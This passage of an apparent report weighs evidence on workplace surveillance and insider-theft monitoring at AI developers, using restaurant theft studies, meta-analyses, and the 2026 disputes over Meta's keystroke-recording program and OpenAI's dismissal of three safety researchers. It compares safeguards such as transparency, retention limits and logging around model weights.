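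The researchers also varied how fairly they treated participants, by changing how polite the administrator was and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat.

These results are a good reason to doubt that monitoring always improves behavior, but they don't help much in predicting theft of trade secrets. Cheating in a short experiment carries almost no risk. Thiel told Brink News that the deviance he studies ranges from sabotage and theft to being late for work, so a higher total could consist mostly of minor offenses. Siegel and colleagues also included research by Thiel's team in their average, so the two findings aren't independent.

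Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offense when punishment follows quickly. Their example is a shop worker who knows that stealing on camera means losing the job.

### Theft monitoring in restaurants

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants in five US chains that installed software called Restaurant Guard. In the most common form of theft, a server took payment for a drink, moved the drink on the computer to the bill of a new customer who had ordered the same thing, and kept the first customer's payment for it. The software searched for patterns like this and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers.

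The chains installed the software at different times, depending on when the vendor's team could get to each restaurant, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with restaurants that were still waiting. For example, weekly theft might fall from $110 to $80 at a restaurant that installs the software, and from $110 to $104 over the same weeks at one that hasn't. The second restaurant's $6 fall must have another cause, such as the season, so the estimated effect of the software is a fall of $24 ($30 minus $6).

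A new detector normally makes theft seem to increase, because the company starts finding thefts it used to miss. To avoid this, the vendor ran the software on old sales records too, so the researchers had the same measure of theft before and after installation.

Detected theft fell by about $24 per restaurant per week, or 22 percent, and the reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent, and tips rose by about 0.3 percentage points.

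Changes in the behavior of existing staff could account for the whole fall in theft. Firing dishonest staff doesn't explain the improvement. Most managers were reluctant to fire anyone, because training a replacement is expensive and the reports implicated a large share of their servers. Many just told staff about the software. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but apparently by choice.

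The rise in revenue was more than 100 times the fall in detected theft. The software may have stopped far more theft than it could detect, or servers who could no longer steal may have worked harder for tips. In the published version of the study, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also considered whether servers found the workplace fairer or thought managers were watching everything more closely.

This is much better evidence about theft than a survey, because it comes from two years of actual sales. But the software checked for only six kinds of theft, so some servers may have switched to other kinds. The study measured sales, theft and departures, but not how servers felt about being watched.

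The restaurant study and the cheating experiment can both be right. Restaurant Guard looked for particular thefts and gave a manager the name of the person responsible, whereas people in the experiment knew only that they were under surveillance. Servers could also replace the lost income honestly. An engineer who expects a large payment from a rival has no honest way to match it at her current job, unless her shares in the company are worth more.

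The vendor had set the software to miss many thefts rather than flag an honest server, and detected theft still fell. An AI developer might also deter some theft with a high alert threshold, as long as staff know about the monitoring.

### What makes the effects better or worse

The reason an employer gives for monitoring seems to affect attitudes more than stress. The 2020 draft by Ravid and colleagues gives these correlations:

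| Stated purpose | Attitudes to work | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance, preventing losses or raising profit | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Training and development | 0.20 | No figure | No figure |
| Administration and safety | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| None given | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Several of these averages come from very few samples. The average for attitudes under training, for example, comes from three samples and could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.61. Siegel and colleagues also found that satisfaction fell more when employers gave no reason for monitoring, but they considered the difference too uncertain to interpret.

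Security monitoring could belong in the first or third row of the table, because the draft puts preventing losses in the first category and protecting employees and organizations from harm in the third. Staff may react as in the first row if they believe the company suspects them of theft, or as in the third if they believe it is protecting their work from spies. The stress figures for the two rows are nearly the same, so a good explanation might improve attitudes without making monitoring less stressful.

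Transparency also seems to help. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more transparently and less invasively. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (September 2025) draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organizations. Of 38 studies on mental health, six found harm from a lack of transparency and eight found harm from constant surveillance. Two found that monitoring for safety made workers feel safer. These counts don't show how large the effects were. Many of the studies also relied on self-reports, and few followed workers over time.

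Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70 percent. Employees who accept monitoring may still be affected by it.

How intrusive monitoring is depends on what the employer records. The draft ranks monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive, and includes reading personal emails in this category. Location tracking comes next, followed by measuring task performance. By this ranking, a language model that scans private messages for discontent would be far more intrusive than a log of repository downloads, with badge readers and cameras in between. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found lower job satisfaction and commitment under close monitoring through cameras, data entry, chat and phone recording.

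Feedback from the monitoring system may make people feel worse. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.27 when the system gave feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. For job satisfaction, the figures were −0.31 and −0.10. But all the samples without feedback came from laboratories, and nearly all those with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may be due more to the setting than to the feedback.

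Some studies suggest that feedback improves routine work. A meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) linked monitoring combined with feedback to higher performance. In one of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, employees whose employer assessed them more often had better call quality. Security monitoring rarely provides this kind of feedback. The closest equivalent is a DLP warning, which alerts an engineer that she may be about to break a rule but doesn't assess how well she works.

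There is less evidence on whether people mind monitoring more when an algorithm does it instead of a person, and the two meta-analyses don't compare them. Eight of the 11 organizations that GAO interviewed warned about employers making decisions from surveillance data without human review. One researcher gave the example of a hotel housekeeper who can't finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor could listen to her explanation, but software might record only that she was late.

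There are good reasons to have a person check alerts, but they don't determine how people feel about being watched. Some engineers might prefer to have software read their messages because it won't gossip about them, while others might find that worse because software can read everything.

US employers have less official advice on monitoring workers than they did two years ago. In October 2024, the Labor Department recommended human oversight, openness about data collection, and a way for workers to correct the data used in important decisions. By January 2025, it had removed the advice from its website. GAO reports that other federal agencies have also withdrawn guidance on digital surveillance or put it under review.

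### Do the findings apply to AI developers?

Most of this research covers monitoring that employers use to get more or better work out of people. Security monitoring usually doesn't set targets or affect pay, so it may cause less of the stress of working against a clock. But it could make engineers worry that an innocent download will look like theft, especially if they think the security team watches people of their nationality more closely.

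Security monitoring can also turn into productivity monitoring. The company already records when people sign in and which programs they use, and a manager may be tempted to use those records in a performance review. Seven of the organizations GAO interviewed warned about using surveillance tools for unintended purposes. Several also said that productivity tools can overlook time spent reading, thinking or helping colleagues, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

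The performance results are particularly hard to apply to research. Of the 32 performance samples that Siegel and colleagues used, 24 came from laboratories, where tasks included making paper airplanes. Half of their studies date from 2009 or earlier. An average effect of zero on simple tasks is weak evidence about whether monitoring makes researchers less inventive. For example, a researcher who knows that behavioral analytics flags unusual reading might stop looking at other teams' documents. She would trigger fewer alerts but might miss an idea that would have improved her project.

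Researchers may also lose more from monitoring than call center workers do, because they usually have more freedom. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research for employers, reports that letting people manage their own work usually builds trust and reduces rule-breaking. Those benefits are likely to disappear if the employer also monitors them.

Many AI researchers can easily change employers. Ethical Systems also reports that heavy monitoring makes candidates less likely to accept a job and may increase turnover. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitoring led an extra 1 percent of a company's 5,000 staff to leave each year. Fifty people would then take what they know elsewhere, some of them to rivals. Even a small effect on departures could therefore involve many more people than the five thieves in the earlier example. Thieves were especially likely to leave the restaurants,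 but the people who left an AI developer might be the ones with the best offers.

None of the studies described here measures how insider-risk software affects researchers' stress, their trust in the company or how much they steal. The restaurant study comes closest because it concerns theft-detection software, but restaurant theft was common, small and easy to count. Information-security researchers have studied whether knowing about monitoring deters people from misusing company systems. In much of that work, they ask employees what they would do in an imagined situation, and the answers are weak evidence about real theft.

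A single AI developer would find it very hard to measure deterrence. Suppose a company normally has five thefts a year, discovers all of them, and monitoring reduces the number by 22 percent, as in the restaurants. The average would fall to 3.9 a year, but the number would vary by about two from year to year by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction, researchers would need about 58 years of records from companies of this size with monitoring and another 58 from companies without it.

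The effect on stress would be much easier to measure. If the company introduced monitoring in some offices before others, as the restaurant chains did, it could survey staff in both groups of offices. With about 320 people in each group, the survey would have the same chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Siegel and colleagues found.

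## Staff reactions at AI companies and ways to lower the cost

Two disputes in 2026 give some idea of how people at AI developers react to monitoring, which studies of call centers and restaurants can't. One was over a Meta program that recorded employees' keystrokes and screens. The other followed OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after a leak investigation.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

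In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it would install software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), was meant to collect training data. Meta wanted to build AI agents that could do office work, and its models still had trouble with things like dropdown menus, according to a memo described in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A spokesman said Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance.

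The software ran only on company devices and in approved programs and websites, though these included Gmail and Google Chat. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the top-rated comment under the announcement was a question about how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reports that Meta left out its staff in Europe, where privacy law doesn't permit this kind of monitoring.

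Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes that Meta's employees agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join. Many still objected to MCI, worrying that it would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta, which was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce, would use the recordings to build agents to replace them. On May 12, staff at several US offices found leaflets calling the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026).

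More than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the program by early June (Quartz, 2026), and the total later passed 1,800. That is about 2 percent of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees, a count that includes people outside the US whom the program didn't cover. Signing a protest is also risky when the employer is cutting jobs, so more people probably objected than signed.

Meta then made some concessions. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) lists stronger privacy protections, exemptions that some staff could request, and an option to pause the recording for 30 minutes. In the memo announcing the changes, Meta said the original protections had gone through "several layers of risk review", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

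About three weeks later, an employee reported that anyone at the company could read sensitive data from the program. The exposure covered 45,000 internal database tables, according to a security notice quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables contained private conversations, performance data and the full text of what staff had typed into AI tools. Meta had found the flaw and issued a fix the week before, but the fix failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked*. Bosworth, who had promised to keep the data tightly controlled, admitted that the rollout hadn't met the standards of Meta's privacy review.

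Meta suspended the program on June 22 and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. The program was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it hadn't canceled MCI permanently and would make it optional if it came back. The program appears not to have restarted since.

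The reaction to MCI is imperfect evidence of how staff would react to security monitoring, because some of the anger was about agents taking their jobs. But the worry about passwords and private messages would apply equally to a security tool that recorded keystrokes and screens.

The exposed tables would also have been very useful to a thief. An engineer who wanted to learn about a restricted project could have read her colleagues' chats and AI prompts about it without leaving a record in the project's repository. An outsider with one stolen employee account might have been able to do the same.

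Meta broke its promise to protect the data, though nobody has shown that it broke its promise to use the data only for training. One employee who saw no evidence of malicious access was still frustrated that Meta hadn't secured the data. Staff who remember this will probably be slower to believe the company's next promise, even about a security program with much better protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

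On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that a new technique made GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the story's source. Its investigators called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload limits for model weights and was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Free Press Journal's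 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision in a statement on October 9, which Financial Express reproduced. They said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

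The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Korbak had worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt was helping with that investigation. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

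Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

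Outsiders can't tell which side is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing a secret or exposing private employment matters, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version.

OpenAI has also disclosed very little about how it investigated. The October 9 statement doesn't describe its methods, and the details about the phones come from the Journal's reporting. The company doesn't appear to have said whether it searched Slack, email or access logs, or used its leak-tracing version of ChatGPT.

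Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak if many innocent people use them, and Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose one of 30 people leaked a document, and 90 percent of leakers use disappearing messages, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. Finding them on someone's phone would raise the probability that she was the leaker from 3.3 percent to 4.9 percent. Using an unapproved app may still break a company rule, but that is a much less serious accusation. An innocent person also can't use the deleted messages to clear her name.

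In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers warned that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their request for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

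The evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from the people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has published a survey of those who stayed. The effect is still plausible, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. Cautious employees may therefore stop talking to outside safety researchers altogether.

That could make the company less secure. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer their questions by November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

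### Safeguards and their security price

A company can avoid some of this harm by limiting what it monitors and how it uses the results, but most of these limits make some thefts easier.

A company can start by publishing the scope of its monitoring, including what it records, who can read the records and how long it keeps them. Some US states require written notice of electronic monitoring, and TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* names California, Connecticut and Delaware. A thief can learn from the published scope what the company doesn't record. An engineer who reads that monitoring covers only laptops may photograph her screen with a phone, but she could probably have guessed that already. Publishing the scope adds little risk as long as the company keeps its alert rules secret. The scope should also cover investigations, so that staff know in advance whether the company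 might ask to see their personal phones.

Limits on how security records can be used would keep them out of performance reviews and AI training. These limits could also prevent an investigator from acting on evidence of something else, such as fraud, so the company should write down any exceptions in advance. Meta's experience suggests that a written promise isn't enough, so the software should open the records only for people assigned to a case.

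A company that monitors assets before people records all activity involving the model weights or a restricted repository, instead of everything each employee does. It collects much less private information this way, but it protects only the assets it has identified. A valuable idea in a new Slack channel would be unprotected until somebody noticed its value.

Hiding employees' names until an alert meets a written threshold protects innocent people from suspicion, but if approval to see a name takes four hours, a thief sending data at 100 megabits per second can steal another 180 GB. Software can prevent most of this loss by stopping the transfer immediately, which doesn't require anyone to know who started it.

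Short retention reduces the damage if someone gets into the records. If Meta had deleted its recordings after 14 days, the June exposure would have included about a quarter of what it had collected since April. But short retention would have kept Google from finding Linwei Ding's first uploads, so a company should keep a small set of records for about two years, covering files sent to outside accounts and access to the weights.

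Elected staff representatives could review a monitoring plan before it starts, then receive regular figures on searches, alerts and false accusations. Meta's employees had warned about this kind of exposure in April, so a formal review might have found the problem before it affected anyone. Carolan reports that in December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals on algorithmic management that emphasize involving workers in such decisions. The main drawback is delay. At the US tax agency, negotiations with the union helped hold up its DLP software. Representatives might also learn details that would help a thief, but they don't need to know the alert thresholds to do this job.

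Staff also need a protected way to raise concerns, and a rule that bars leak investigators from searching for the people who use it. A thief could abuse this by sending secrets to an accomplice and calling it a safety report. The company can reduce that risk by naming the people who may receive reports and providing a secure messaging tool that keeps copies of messages only an outside lawyer can open.

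Anthropic has a clearer rule about what employees can say than the one OpenAI's researchers describe. In October it agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories. One exception is model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. But the OpenAI researchers were particularly worried about new architectures that would make models harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry couldn't take the details to METR and would need another protected route, perhaps to a board member.

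### Recording every screen or guarding the weights

Suppose a company with 5,000 staff is choosing between two systems. One captures every employee's screen every ten seconds, as in the earlier storage example. The other covers only the 100 people who can reach the systems that hold model weights. It logs their commands, every read of the weights and every connection out of the enclave, which produces 10,000 one-kilobyte records per person per day. The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per working day for both. As before, the storage figures treat every day as a working day.

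| | Screen capture for all staff | Strict logging around weights |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded | 5,000 | 100 |
| Data collected in a year | 1,051 TB | 0.37 TB |
| Private information | Anything on a screen, including messages, passwords and medical letters | Little beyond names, commands and times |
| False alerts in a year | 1,250 | 25 |
| An administrator copies the weights with a script | Perhaps one harmless-looking command | Visible |
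| An engineer uploads code to a private account | Visible | Not visible |
| A researcher photographs a document with a phone | Shows the open document, but not the phone | Not visible |
| Somebody hides a recorder in a meeting room | Not visible | Not visible |

Screen capture collects almost 2,900 times as much data and covers 50 times as many people. It can show more kinds of theft, but only if somebody looks at the right image. The system would produce 14.4 million images a day. An analyst who looked at one every second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so the company would need 500 analysts to look at them all. It could use AI to search the images instead, but then a model would be reading everyone's private messages.

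Strict logging of access to the weights protects the company's largest secret much better, without affecting 98 percent of staff. Its main weakness is that it wouldn't detect theft of source code or research documents.

The company could fill much of that gap by also recording when a work laptop sends a file to an outside account that the company hasn't approved. If each employee sent two such files a day, a year of one-kilobyte records would take up less than 4 GB. The rule would apply to everyone but wouldn't record what they read or typed. This combination is probably a better starting point for an AI developer than screen capture, which it could reserve for investigations of a specific person that somebody outside the security team has approved.
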